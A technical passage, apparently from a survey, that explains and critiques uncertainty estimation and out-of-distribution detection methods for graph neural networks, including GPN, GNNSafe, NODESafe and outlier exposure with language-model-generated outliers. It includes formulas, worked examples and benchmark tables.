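The last two axioms assume homophily, meaning that connected nodes should have similar uncertainty as well as similar classes. This is reasonable for an edge between two ID papers on the same topic. But when an edge connects an ID node to an OOD node, the second axiom requires the ID node to lower the OOD node's uncertainty. Stadler and colleagues do not try to cover heterophilous graphs, where they accept that neighbours may reasonably differ in uncertainty.

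### How the Graph Posterior Network works

Their model, the Graph Posterior Network (GPN), computes evidence for each node separately before it uses any edges.

**Feature encoder.** A small neural network turns the features of node $v$ into a short vector $z_v$. It sees only that node.

**One density per class.** For each class, GPN learns a probability density over these vectors. It uses a normalising flow, a learned invertible transformation that reshapes a simple distribution while keeping its total probability at 1. The evidence from features is

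$$\beta_c^{\text{ft}}(v)=N\,P(z_v\mid c)\,P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of class $c$ and $N$ is a fixed "certainty budget". Because each density integrates to 1, more evidence in one region leaves less for the others.

This avoids energy's flaw of assigning high confidence to extreme inputs. Suppose $z$ is one-dimensional, $N=100$, and two equally common classes have normal densities centred at 1 and −1 with standard deviation 1. A node at $z=1$ gets evidence of about (19.9, 2.7). A node at $z=10$, which energy would rank as highly familiar, gets practically (0, 0).

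Stadler and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the evidence of an isolated node goes to zero as its features grow without limit. They give no such guarantee for OOD nodes close to the training data. The encoder may also discard features that do not help predict the label, in which case anomalies in those features do not affect the density.

**Spreading by personalised PageRank.** Imagine a random walk that starts at $v$. At each step, it stops with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise moves along a random edge. The weight $\Pi_{vu}$ is the probability that it stops at $u$:

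$$\Pi=\varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\varepsilon)^k\hat A^k,\qquad \beta_c^{\text{agg}}(v)=\sum_u\Pi_{vu}\,\beta_c^{\text{ft}}(u).$$

$\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix with each row scaled to sum to 1. Nearby nodes get most of the weight, and the weights also sum to 1. GPN approximates the sum with a few averaging steps.

GPN starts with a uniform prior of one count per class and adds the evidence spread through the graph, giving $\alpha_c(v)=1+\beta_c^{\text{agg}}(v)$. A node that receives no evidence keeps the uniform prior.

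GPN trains these parts together. The loss is the expected cross-entropy minus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. Minimising cross-entropy alone would push the evidence for the correct class ever higher, and the entropy term counteracts this. The amount of evidence therefore depends partly on $\lambda$, which is one reason Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues doubt that such models measure epistemic uncertainty (*Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification Through Information Growth*, 2026).

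### A worked example

Suppose node $v$ has strange features and no evidence of its own. Neighbour $a$ has strong evidence for the first class, and neighbour $b$ has evidence for the second.

| Node | Evidence from features | Weight | Contribution to $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | (0, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 0) |
| $a$ | (18, 2) | 0.3 | (5.4, 0.6) |
| $b$ | (1, 9) | 0.2 | (0.2, 1.8) |
| Sum | | 1.0 | (5.6, 2.4) |

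Adding the prior gives $\alpha=(6.6,\,3.4)$, so GPN predicts the first class with probability 0.66. From the features of $v$ alone, GPN would have produced $\alpha=(1,1)$ and given each class probability 0.5. If $v$ is an ordinary paper whose text has been corrupted, its neighbours have probably improved the prediction.

They have also hidden the anomaly by raising the total count from 2 to 10, which lowers vacuity from 1 to 0.2. If $v$ had ordinary features with evidence (10, 0), the same neighbours would give $\alpha=(11.6,\,3.4)$, a total of 15. The strange features still lower $v$'s total by five, but many ordinary nodes could have a total of 10 because their neighbours have little evidence.

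The difference can be smaller in practice. Meneghini and colleagues use $\varepsilon=0.1$ for CoraML, which guarantees a node only a tenth of the weight in its own total. If $v$ has a weight of 0.1 and its neighbours share the rest in the same 3:2 ratio, its total is 16.4 when its features are strange and 17.4 when they are ordinary.

### With and without neighbours

GPN provides two epistemic scores, one from the evidence before spreading and one from the evidence after. Stadler and colleagues report the AUROCs below, in percent, for left-out classes and Gaussian noise.

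| Dataset | Left-out classes, features only | Left-out classes, with neighbours | Gaussian features, features only | Gaussian features, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 80.95 | 86.28 | 100.00 | 56.51 |
| Amazon Photo | 76.57 | 91.98 | 100.00 | 61.89 |
| Arxiv | 62.17 | 74.82 | 95.54 | 55.85 |

Neither score serves both cases, so a user would have to know which kind of OOD node to expect before choosing one.

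In the experiments, as in the worked example, GPN used evidence from neighbours to classify noisy nodes correctly. With neighbours, it classified 81.53% of the noisy CoraML papers correctly, compared with 18.37% for the GCN. Its accuracy fell by less than 5% with Gaussian noise on 80% of the nodes, while the other models lost more than half of theirs with noise on only 20%.

The two scores rank different papers as most uncertain, even on unaltered data. Some of the CoraML papers with the least evidence from features have abstracts that contain little more than a report number, such as "Internal Report 97-01". After spreading, 78 of the 100 most uncertain papers lie outside the largest connected part of the graph, compared with only about 6% of all CoraML papers. The second score therefore largely reflects how isolated a paper is in the graph.

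### Is conflict a lack of knowledge?

Nodes $a$ and $b$ disagree about the class of $v$. GPN adds their weighted counts, so the disagreement makes the prediction less decisive without reducing the total evidence. For example, two neighbours with equal weight and evidence of (99, 9) and (9, 99) produce (54, 54), which is strong evidence for an even split. GPN treats conflict between neighbours as aleatoric uncertainty, as the third axiom requires.

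Damke and Hüllermeier (2024) dispute this in *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*. Conflict is aleatoric only if more data would not resolve it, and in node classification, more data means a larger graph. If $v$ gains neighbours as the graph grows, and most of them resemble $v$, they will eventually outweigh the one that does not. The conflict was then reducible, so a model should have counted it as epistemic.

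Their argument depends on whether neighbourhoods grow. In the Barabási–Albert model, a standard account of how citation and social networks develop, a node's expected number of neighbours grows with the square root of the size of the graph. A paper with 4 neighbours in a graph of 1,000 papers would have about 40 once the graph reached 100,000. A pixel in an image has a fixed number of neighbours, so GPN's treatment of conflict is reasonable for images.

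Damke and Hüllermeier's argument requires homophily as well as graph growth. A paper that belongs equally to two topics may keep gaining neighbours from both, and a larger graph would then provide more evidence of the split.

They propose a variant of GPN that averages the nodes' distributions instead of their counts:

$$Q_v=\sum_u\Pi_{vu}\,\mathrm{Dir}\!\left(1+\beta^{\text{ft}}(u)\right).$$

The GPN variant GPN-LOP uses linear opinion pooling, a method from decision analysis for combining the forecasts of several experts. *CUQ-GNN* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024) shows that the original GPN also performs a kind of pooling, because averaging the counts is equivalent to multiplying the nodes' densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling the result. Multiplying two densities with opposed peaks gives a single peak between them, whereas the weighted sum in GPN-LOP keeps both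 peaks.

### The same example under pooling

With pooling, the distribution for $v$ is a mixture of Dir(1, 1), Dir(19, 3) and Dir(2, 10), with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean probability of the first class is

$$0.5\cdot\tfrac12+0.3\cdot\tfrac{19}{22}+0.2\cdot\tfrac{2}{12}\approx0.54,$$

compared with 0.66 for GPN. Both methods choose the first class, but pooling only just does so, because half of the mixture is still the uniform distribution from $v$ itself.

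The entropy decomposition used for ensembles applies here too, with averages over the distribution instead of over ensemble members. In bits:

| Distribution for $v$ | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From features alone | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Averaged counts (GPN) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Averaged distributions (GPN-LOP) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

(The parts in the GPN row do not sum exactly to the total because of rounding.) Pooling raises the epistemic uncertainty of $v$ above its value without neighbours, whereas GPN reduces it to a quarter of that value. Meneghini and colleagues give a formula that splits the pooled epistemic uncertainty into two parts. About 0.16 bits come from uncertainty within the three distributions, mostly that of $v$, and the other 0.19 bits come from disagreement between their means.

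The disagreement term can be a problem for OOD detection. If $v$ has ordinary features again, with evidence (10, 0), less of its epistemic uncertainty comes from within the distributions, but $v$ disagrees more strongly with $b$. The two changes almost cancel, so the epistemic uncertainty is still 0.35 bits. This score cannot separate a strange node from an ordinary one with a conflicting neighbour, even though GPN's total count differs between them (10 and 15).

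Damke and Hüllermeier's results on CoraML fit this concern. For left-out classes, the epistemic part of GPN-LOP's entropy had an AUROC of 45.18%, which is worse than guessing, while the aleatoric part had 88.51%. The model's average total count, which ignores disagreement, had 84.72%. The problem did not appear on Amazon Photo, where the epistemic part had an AUROC of 80.02% and the total count had 76.63%. Counting conflict as epistemic may be right in principle for a growing graph, but it does not reliably improve OOD detection.

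Damke and Hüllermeier's comparison of GPN-LOP with GPN on Gaussian noise may be unreliable. They report that GPN classified only 17.86% of the noisy CoraML nodes correctly, against 81.74% for GPN-LOP, and conclude that GPN-LOP is unusually robust. But Stadler and colleagues had found 81.53% for GPN, and Meneghini and colleagues later found 79%. Damke and Hüllermeier also ran GPN with two different ways of weighting the edges, and the two versions had the same accuracy as each other on each of the six datasets. This would happen if GPN assigned every noisy node to the same class, so a numerical fault seems more likely than a weakness in averaging counts.

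GPN-LOP is also harder to compute than GPN because it needs the weight between every pair of nodes, whereas GPN can spread its counts one step at a time. Damke and Hüllermeier make this feasible on the larger graphs by dropping very small weights. When Meneghini and colleagues ran GPN-LOP on Arxiv, it exceeded their GPU's 80 GB of memory.

### Averaging features before counting evidence

Whether a conflict is reducible may vary between graphs, or between parts of one graph, so Damke and Hüllermeier's second model, CUQ-GNN, learns how to combine neighbours. An encoder processes each node's features, and ordinary graph layers mix the results along the edges. The model then estimates one density per class and turns the densities into evidence, without spreading the evidence afterwards. CUQ-GNN therefore reverses GPN's order, and it lacks GPN's guarantees.

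In the CUQ-GNN paper's experiments, CUQ-GNN usually classified nodes at least as well as GPN. One of its largest leads was on Arxiv, where a version with PageRank layers reached 74.38% accuracy and GPN reached 55.36%. However, Stadler and colleagues had earlier reported 73.84% for GPN. In OOD detection, GPN scored best most often on left-out classes, and CUQ-GNN did so on Gaussian noise.

Meneghini and colleagues reran all of these models on the same tests. The table gives their results for CoraML, in percent. "Epistemic" and "aleatoric" refer to the entropy decomposition, and the last column is the accuracy on nodes with Gaussian noise. CUQ-GNN has three versions, which differ in their graph layers. (GAT layers learn how much weight to give each neighbour.)

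| Model | Left-out classes, aleatoric AUROC | Left-out classes, epistemic AUROC | Coin-toss features, epistemic AUROC | Gaussian features, epistemic AUROC | Gaussian features, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-BGCN with GKDE | 89.0 | 36.8 | 36.2 | 100.0 | 24 |
| GPN | 83.6 | 83.7 | 57.7 | 58.3 | 79 |
| GPN-LOP | 86.5 | 50.7 | 67.3 | 83.6 | 84 |
| CUQ-GNN, PageRank layers | 76.1 | 66.5 | 59.6 | 100.0 | 8 |
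| CUQ-GNN, GAT layers | 69.7 | 56.2 | 53.7 | 100.0 | 7 |
| CUQ-GNN, GCN layers | 71.5 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 100.0 | 11 |

The Gaussian columns show the effect of the order of operations. GPN and GPN-LOP turn features into evidence before passing it between neighbours, so a node with extreme features contributes almost nothing and its neighbours determine the prediction. CUQ-GNN averages the features first, and the extreme values push the average far from the training data. The resulting density is very low, which reveals the anomaly, but the neighbours' information is lost and accuracy falls below the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes.

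CUQ-GNN's perfect AUROC comes from a test in which Meneghini and colleagues altered one node at a time and compared its score with those of the unaltered test nodes. An extreme node would also distort its neighbours' averages, and a detector might flag those neighbours too, but the test does not count such false alarms. On coin-toss features, which are less extreme, all three versions of CUQ-GNN stay below 60% AUROC, so averaging still hides a moderate anomaly, as it does in a GCN.

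S-BGCN's 36.8% on left-out classes uses only the epistemic part of the entropy, which measures how much the predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Zhao and colleagues had already found this measure unreliable. On Amazon Photo, its AUROC was 32.2%, compared with 93.4% for the same model's vacuity. They suggest that training on the whole graph, including the features of unlabelled nodes, makes the predictions too stable for their variation to reveal unfamiliar nodes. Meneghini and colleagues did not test vacuity, so their figures do not show S-BGCN's best performance.

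GPN-GD, an extension of GPN that Hart and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a training penalty that depends on distances between pairs of nodes. In the rerun, one version raised the epistemic AUROC on left-out classes from 83.7% to 87.9% on CoraML and from 76.9% to 85.7% on PubMed. On Amazon Computers, however, the same version classified only 38.1% of ID nodes correctly and had an epistemic AUROC of 51.1%. Hidden anomalies also remained a problem, with an AUROC of 54.5% on Gaussian features in CoraML.

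## Passing a detection score along the edges

GPN spreads evidence before it predicts a class, so it needs its own architecture and training. In 2023, Wu and colleagues proposed GNNSafe, a simpler method that keeps an ordinary classifier and averages only its energy scores over the graph. Many later detectors build on it.

### How GNNSafe works

GNNSafe has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary GNN to classify the labelled ID nodes.
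2. Compute the energy $E_i^{(0)}$ of every node $i$ from its logits.
3. Update all the energies $K$ times with the formula below.
4. Flag node $i$ as OOD if its final energy $E_i^{(K)}$ is above a threshold.

$$E_i^{(k)}=\alpha E_i^{(k-1)}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}E_j^{(k-1)}$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours and $d_i$ is their number. The defaults are $K=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so each update moves a node's energy halfway to the mean of its neighbours' energies. After two updates, the node's original energy still has a weight of at least one quarter. Because a two-layer GCN already uses information from nodes up to two edges away, the final score can depend on nodes four edges away.

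Suppose four OOD papers all link to each other and have energies of −5, −2, −2 and −3, and the detector flags energies above −4. Without propagation, it misses the paper at −5. The mean energy of that paper's neighbours is −2.33, so the first update raises its energy to −3.67 and the second to −3.22. The other three end at −2.89, −2.89 and −3.00, so the detector now flags all four.

Unlike GPN, GNNSafe spreads its scores after the classifier has made its prediction, so the predicted class never changes. It also needs less memory. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, GPN ran out of memory on Arxiv with a 24 GB GPU, but GNNSafe did not.

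One unfamiliar neighbour also affects an average of energies more than an average of evidence, because energy is a logarithm and evidence is a count. The average of counts of 10,000 and 1 is about 5,000, which is still strong support. Averaging their logarithms corresponds to a count of only 100.

### What the propositions establish

Wu and colleagues support the method with two propositions, one of which is that training tends to lower the energy of ID nodes. As explained earlier, this may not hold for a misclassified node, and nothing in ordinary training raises the energy of OOD nodes.

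The other proposition is that each update moves a node's energy towards the mean of its neighbours. This follows directly from the formula. If $m_i$ is that mean, then

$$E_i^{(k)}-E_i^{(k-1)}=(1-\alpha)\left(m_i-E_i^{(k-1)}\right).$$

This holds for any numbers on any graph, even random ones, so it can't show that the scores separate ID from OOD nodes.

Wu and colleagues suggest that propagation can widen the gap between the two groups, but its main benefit is different. Suppose that there are no mixed edges, and weight each node by its number of neighbours. The average energy of each group then stays exactly the same, because

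$$\sum_i d_i\,\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}E_j=\sum_j d_j E_j .$$

In the example above, the average is −3 before and after propagation. Propagation helps by reducing the spread around each group's average, so fewer nodes fall on the wrong side of the threshold. If the OOD group has the lower average, less spread makes the ranking more consistently wrong. Mixed edges usually also bring the two averages closer together.

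Propagation can therefore make detection less accurate. Tolloso and Bacciu found in 2025 that when left-out classes served as the out-of-distribution nodes, GNNSafe had a lower AUROC than plain energy on all four of their heterophilous graphs. The largest drop was on Patents, from 43.33% to 27.35%. On Reddit2, plain energy had a similar AUROC of 43.93%, but propagation raised it to 61.99%, so the AUROC of plain energy is a poor guide to whether propagation will help.

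### Where the gains come from

The original experiments gave more favourable results, but many of them had no mixed edges. In the altered-structure test, for example, the OOD nodes form a separate random graph.

In the altered-feature test, the whole original graph is ID, so the OOD nodes must be additional ones. They are presumably a second copy of the graph with new features, and the results fit this reading. When ID is the positive class, a detector that gives every node the same score has an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of ID nodes in the test. That share would be about 27% in a test with 1,000 ID papers and 2,708 OOD papers, the number in the full graph. ODIN's area was about 27% in both tests on Cora.

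The table compares the AUROC (in percent) of plain energy and GNNSafe. The last column is the net share of wrongly ordered OOD-ID pairs that propagation corrects.

| Test | Separate OOD graph? | Energy | GNNSafe | Pairs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, altered structure | yes | 71.73 | 87.52 | 56% |
| Cora, interpolated features | presumably | 86.15 | 93.44 | 53% |
| Cora, left-out classes | no | 91.40 | 92.80 | 16% |
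| Amazon Photo, altered structure | yes | 98.51 | 99.58 | 72% |
| Amazon Photo, interpolated features | presumably | 97.87 | 98.55 | 32% |
| Amazon Photo, left-out classes | no | 93.81 | 97.35 | 57% |
| Coauthor CS, altered structure | yes | 96.18 | 99.60 | 90% |
| Coauthor CS, interpolated features | presumably | 97.88 | 99.64 | 83% |
| Coauthor CS, left-out classes | no | 95.87 | 97.23 | 33% |
| Twitch, other regions | yes | 51.24 | 66.82 | 32% |
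| Arxiv, later papers | no | 64.20 | 71.06 | 19% |

On all three graphs with artificial tests, propagation corrects a larger share of pairs when the OOD data come from altered structure than when they come from left-out classes. The gain of almost 16 points on Cora comes from a test in which GNNSafe never averages an ID node with an OOD node. This gain seems reproducible, since *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* reports a gain of 14.5 points from propagation in the same test. But the left-out-class results, which still favour propagation by 1.4 to 3.5 points, are a better guide to practice because a paper on a new topic usually cites some existing work.

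Detection can fail even when the OOD nodes are in a separate graph. The Twitch average combines AUROCs of 87.90% on the Russian graph, 63.49% on the French and only 49.07% on the Spanish. On Arxiv, propagation adds 4.7 points for papers from 2018 and 10.7 for papers from 2020, perhaps because the newest papers cite fewer papers from before 2015.

Wu and colleagues also tried up to 64 updates. AUROC rose and then fell, because too much averaging makes different nodes' scores nearly equal. Values of $\alpha$ around 0.5 or 0.7 worked best. On Cora, GNNSafe was competitive even with a classifier that ignores edges, so propagating the scores can supply much of the graph information that such a classifier lacks.

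### Extreme energies and NODESafe

An average is sensitive to extreme values. If the energy of −5 in the example of four linked papers were −17 instead, the four energies after two updates would be about −7.2, −5.6, −5.6 and −5.7. All are below the threshold of −4, so the detector would miss all four papers. Without propagation, it would miss only one.

*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) identifies two causes of extreme energies. First, energy has no limit. Second, adding a constant $s$ to all of a node's logits lowers its energy by $s$ without changing its class probabilities, so the classification loss doesn't prevent such shifts.

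Their method, NODESafe, adds two penalties to the training loss. Let $\lVert z_v\rVert$ be the length of node $v$'s logit vector, $S_v$ the sum of its logits, and $\bar M$ and $\bar S$ the averages of these quantities over nodes. The penalties are

$$L_{\text{bound}}=\frac{1}{\bar M}\,\mathbb E_v\!\left[(\lVert z_v\rVert-\bar M)^2\right],\qquad L_{\text{uniform}}=\frac{1}{\bar S}\,\mathbb E_v\!\left[(S_v-\bar S)^2\right].$$

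$L_{\text{bound}}$ encourages all logit vectors to have similar lengths, and $L_{\text{uniform}}$ discourages shifts that affect all of a node's logits. By default, NODESafe gives $L_{\text{bound}}$ a weight of 0.999 and $L_{\text{uniform}}$ a weight of 0.001. It then propagates energies as GNNSafe does.

If every logit vector has length $M$, energy is bounded, but the lower bound given by Yang and colleagues, $-\log C-M/\sqrt C$, is too high. For seven classes and $M=10$, their bound is −5.7, yet a node with one logit of 10 and six of 0 has a logit vector of length 10 and an energy of −10.0. Their derivation finds a point where all the logits are equal, which is not where energy is lowest. Since no logit can exceed $M$, a valid lower bound is $-\log C-M$, or −11.9 here. Energy is therefore still bounded, but over a wider range. The penalties also apply only to training nodes, so a test node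 with unusual features could still have extreme logits.

Yang and colleagues report that NODESafe has a lower FPR95, the share of OOD nodes missed at a fixed threshold, than GNNSafe. The average reduction was 28.4 percentage points for altered structure, 18 for interpolated features and 29.2 for Twitch, but only 6.8 for left-out classes and 2.7 for Arxiv. The large reductions again come from tests where the OOD nodes are in a separate graph.

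The Twitch average also masks worse detection on the Russian graph. NODESafe raised AUROC from 49.07% to 94.44% on the Spanish graph and from 63.49% to 96.12% on the French, but on the Russian graph AUROC fell from 87.90% to 79.40% and FPR95 rose from 43.95% to 90.24%.

Averaged over the three Cora tests, GNNSafe had an AUROC of 91.25%. Adding $L_{\text{bound}}$ alone raised it to 92.57%, and adding both penalties raised it to 94.39%. Adding $L_{\text{uniform}}$ alone lowered it to 69.25%, so correcting shifts without also controlling the lengths made detection worse.

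Later experiments confirm that the gain on left-out classes is modest. *Both Topology and Text Matter* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on six graphs. NODESafe's AUROC was 0.6 to 3.7 points higher on five of them and 0.7 points lower on WikiCS, a graph of linked Wikipedia articles.

### Training with example outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, adds examples of OOD inputs to the training data. Wu and colleagues apply it to graphs in GNNSafe++. If $I$ is the set of labelled ID nodes, $O$ the set of example outliers and $\tilde E$ the energy after propagation, GNNSafe++ adds this term to the classification loss:

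$$L_{\text{reg}}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\max(0,\tilde E_i-t_{\text{in}})^2+\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{j\in O}\max(0,t_{\text{out}}-\tilde E_j)^2 .$$

With $t_{\text{in}}=-5$ and $t_{\text{out}}=-1$, an ID node has no penalty if its energy is at or below −5, and an outlier has none if its energy is at or above −1. Either kind of node has a penalty of 4 if its energy is −3.

GNNSafe++ uses the shifts that NODESafe discourages. Because a shift changes a node's energy but not its class probabilities, Wu and colleagues prove that the energy targets need not conflict with classification. The proof applies to the best possible solution, which a GCN with shared weights may not reach. Accuracy hardly changed in the original experiments, but when Ma and colleagues ran GNNSafe++ on PubMed with left-out classes, accuracy on ID papers was 81.89%, compared with 90.72% for GNNSafe.

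On Twitch, GNNSafe++ reached an AUROC of 95.36%, compared with 66.82% for GNNSafe. Outlier exposure without propagation reached 84.50%, so both outlier exposure and propagation contributed. The outliers used in training were users from the English graph, and the test used the Spanish, French and Russian graphs. Training on outliers from one foreign region is a large advantage if the test regions differ from Germany in similar ways.

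The gains were smaller elsewhere. On Arxiv, with papers from 2015 and 2016 as outliers, AUROC rose from 71.06% to 74.77%. When the outliers were left-out classes, AUROC changed by less than one point on Cora, Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS.

### Outliers from language models

Real outliers are often unavailable, but a language model can supply substitutes if the nodes have text. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to do this, together called GOE-LLM. GOE-identifier gives GPT-4o-mini 200 unlabelled nodes and the names of the ID classes, then uses the nodes that match none of those classes as outliers. GOE-generator has the language model write new titles and abstracts, but it needs the names of the unseen classes. Both then train the classifier with a loss like that of GNNSafe++.

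When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to separate ID from OOD nodes, it was right for 71.9% of Cora papers and 84.1% of PubMed papers. They argue that the ID papers it mistakes for OOD are still useful as outliers because they often lie near the boundary between ID and OOD. On PubMed, adding just three generated papers raised AUROC from 59.54% to 74.01%, and adding twenty raised it to 80.43%.

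LECT, a method by Ma and colleagues, does not need the names of unseen classes. It adds artificial nodes and links each one to a few random ID nodes. Given the ID class names and the labels of the linked nodes, a language model generates a different category and a text for it. LECT trains the classifier to give each artificial node a higher energy than the ID nodes linked to it. This comparison replaces the fixed targets $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$. In their experiments, using texts from unrelated datasets worked less well than using generated ones, but better than training without outliers.

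LG-Plug, by Zhu and colleagues, looks for groups of outliers instead of judging each node alone. It clusters the unlabelled nodes and uses a language model to categorise a few nodes near the centre of each cluster. It uses nodes from a cluster as outliers only if the most common categories there include no ID class. Without the restriction to nodes near the centre, AUROC on Arxiv was 87.22%, slightly below the 87.98% that GNNSafe reached without any outliers, so poor outliers can make detection worse.

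The table gives AUROC on left-out classes, in percent. Each cell shows GNNSafe's score first, then the new method's score from the same experiment. LECT's figures are for Llama 3, the best of the four language models that Ma and colleagues tried.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOE-identifier | 90.73 → 92.64 | 76.54 → 81.07 | 59.54 → 89.85 |
| GOE-generator | 90.73 → 92.21 | 76.54 → 79.56 | 59.54 → 79.08 |
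| LECT | 92.23 → 94.30 | 81.20 → 88.09 | 82.55 → 89.36 |
| LG-Plug with GNNSafe | 89.80 → 95.24 | 79.01 → 88.82 | 88.42 → 92.74 |

All of the methods improve on GNNSafe, but the 30-point gain on PubMed is unusually large because GNNSafe did so badly in that experiment. GNNSafe scored at least 23 points higher in the other two experiments, probably because of differences in the left-out classes or the text features.

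GOE-LLM and LG-Plug also have some access to real OOD nodes. GOE-identifier and LG-Plug choose outliers from the graph's unlabelled nodes, which include nodes from the left-out classes, so they may train on some of the nodes they later have to detect. Xu and colleagues also used real OOD nodes for validation, to choose the weight of the outlier loss and decide when to stop training. A user with no known OOD nodes could not do this.

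Zhu and colleagues also tested GRASP (Longfei Ma and colleagues, 2024), which adds edges to the graph before propagating scores. Without a language model, GRASP had a higher AUROC than GOE-LLM and two other language-model detectors on all six graphs. Adding LG-Plug's outliers to GRASP raised its AUROC on every graph, for example from 83.53% to 90.42% on Citeseer.

### Detecting unseen classes by name

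*GLIP-OOD* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained model, GraphCLIP, instead of training a classifier. GraphCLIP was pretrained on other graphs to match a node and its surroundings with a text description. GLIP-OOD compares each node with the names of the ID classes and of some possible OOD classes. A node gets a higher OOD score when the ID names account for a smaller share of its total similarity to all the names.

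The results depend heavily on the choice of OOD names. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for the real names of the left-out classes and for names that GPT-4o-mini invented after reading a sample of unlabelled nodes.

| Graph | GNNSafe | GLIP-OOD, invented names | GLIP-OOD, real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.18 | 75.73 | 88.10 |
| Citeseer | 78.36 | 79.63 | 87.45 |
| Ele-Computers | 74.38 | 72.65 | 87.42 |
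| Wiki-CS | 89.25 | 82.04 | 92.82 |

GLIP-OOD needs no labelled nodes, but with invented names for the unseen classes it beats GNNSafe only on Citeseer. With the real names it beats GNNSafe on all four graphs, but a user who knows those names already knows much of what the detector is supposed to discover. The names are useful even without a graph. SBERT, a language model that compares only a node's text with the class names, reached 85.11% on Cora and 86.62% on Citeseer when given all the real names.

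## When propagation mixes uncertain and confident nodes

Averaging scores over neighbours reduces noise, but each edge between an ID node and an OOD node also raises the ID node's energy and lowers the OOD node's. Detection improves only if the noise reduction outweighs this loss of separation. We can calculate the size of both effects with a simple model.

### The gap and the noise

Suppose every node has $d$ neighbours, and a fraction $h$ of them are the same kind as the node, ID or OOD. ID nodes have a mean energy of $\mu_I$ and OOD nodes have a higher mean of $\mu_O$, so the gap is $\Delta=\mu_O-\mu_I$. Each node's energy varies independently around its group's mean, with standard deviation $\sigma$.

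In the GNNSafe update of Wu and colleagues, with $\alpha=0.5$, a node's new energy is half its old energy plus half its neighbours' average. The new group means are

$$\mu_O'=\tfrac12\mu_O+\tfrac12\left[h\mu_O+(1-h)\mu_I\right],\qquad \mu_I'=\tfrac12\mu_I+\tfrac12\left[h\mu_I+(1-h)\mu_O\right].$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the new gap, and adding the variances gives the new noise:

$$\Delta'=h\,\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\sigma\sqrt{0.25+\frac{0.25}{d}}.$$

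Since $h$ is at most 1, the gap never grows, so propagation helps only if it removes noise faster than it closes the gap.

The table shows the separation, which is the gap divided by the noise, for $\Delta=2$, $\sigma=1$ and $d=10$. The AUROC in brackets assumes normally distributed energies. The last column also assumes that a node's neighbours share no other neighbours.

| Share of own kind, $h$ | Before | After one update | After two updates |
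|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 (92%) | 3.43 (99%) | 5.09 (nearly 100%) |
| 0.5 | 2.00 (92%) | 1.91 (91%) | 1.57 (87%) |
| 0.3 | 2.00 (92%) | 1.14 (79%) | 0.57 (66%) |

One update helps a node with $d$ neighbours if $h$ is greater than $\sqrt{0.25+0.25/d}$. This break-even point rises from 0.52 for ten neighbours to 0.56 for four and 0.71 for one, because averaging over fewer neighbours removes less noise.

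The model implies that the two groups are the same size, since each mixed edge has one end in each group. If the sizes differ, the average of the two groups' values of $h$ determines how much the gap shrinks. When nodes are connected at random, this average is 0.5 no matter how rare OOD nodes are. It is also about 0.5 when a few scattered OOD nodes have only ID neighbors, because $h$ is 0 for the OOD nodes and nearly 1 for the ID nodes.

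Real gains are smaller than those in the table because the errors of connected nodes are correlated. If the noise had a correlation of 0.5 between any two nodes in a neighbourhood, one update would reduce it only to 0.80 instead of 0.52. At $h=0.9$, the separation would then reach 2.25 instead of 3.43, and the break-even point would rise to 0.80.

### A test of the signal-to-noise argument

*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad et al., 2026), an audit mainly about model selection, tested a similar account on real graphs, but for anomaly detection and with features averaged instead of scores. If the features of anomalies differ from those of normal nodes by $\delta$ on average, replacing each node's features with its neighbourhood's mean changes the difference to $h\delta$ and the noise from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt d$, where $h$ is the same-class share of the neighbourhood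 and $d$ is its size. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore changes by a factor of $h\sqrt d$, and averaging should help whenever $h>1/\sqrt d$. For a neighbourhood of 25 nodes, a same-class share of just over 20% would be enough.

They tested this rule on a detector that needs no trained model and measures how far a node's features are from those of typical normal nodes. The rule correctly predicted whether averaging would raise AUROC for 8 of 16 anomaly classes, no better than chance. Real neighbourhoods are so large that the rule almost always predicts a gain, but averaging tends to lower AUROC for classes that are already easy to separate by their features.

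In Coauthor CS, for example, averaging lowered AUROC for six of eight classes, although at least 64% of a typical node's neighbours belonged to its own class. The highest AUROC for these classes was between 88% and nearly 100%, which left little room for improvement. Hossain and colleagues also blame correlated noise. The classes' gains still correlated fairly well with the margin $h-1/\sqrt d$ (rank correlation 0.756), so the model is more useful for explaining differences between classes than for deciding whether to propagate.

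The formula also fails for some classes in their larger set of 37. In ogbn-mag, a graph of papers, the median node in 11 classes has a same-class share of zero. Under the formula, averaging should erase the signal for such nodes, yet six of these classes gained, by up to 24 points. The model treats all other neighbours as ordinary, but a node can also stand out because of the kind of nodes it links to.

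### What happens when mixed edges disappear

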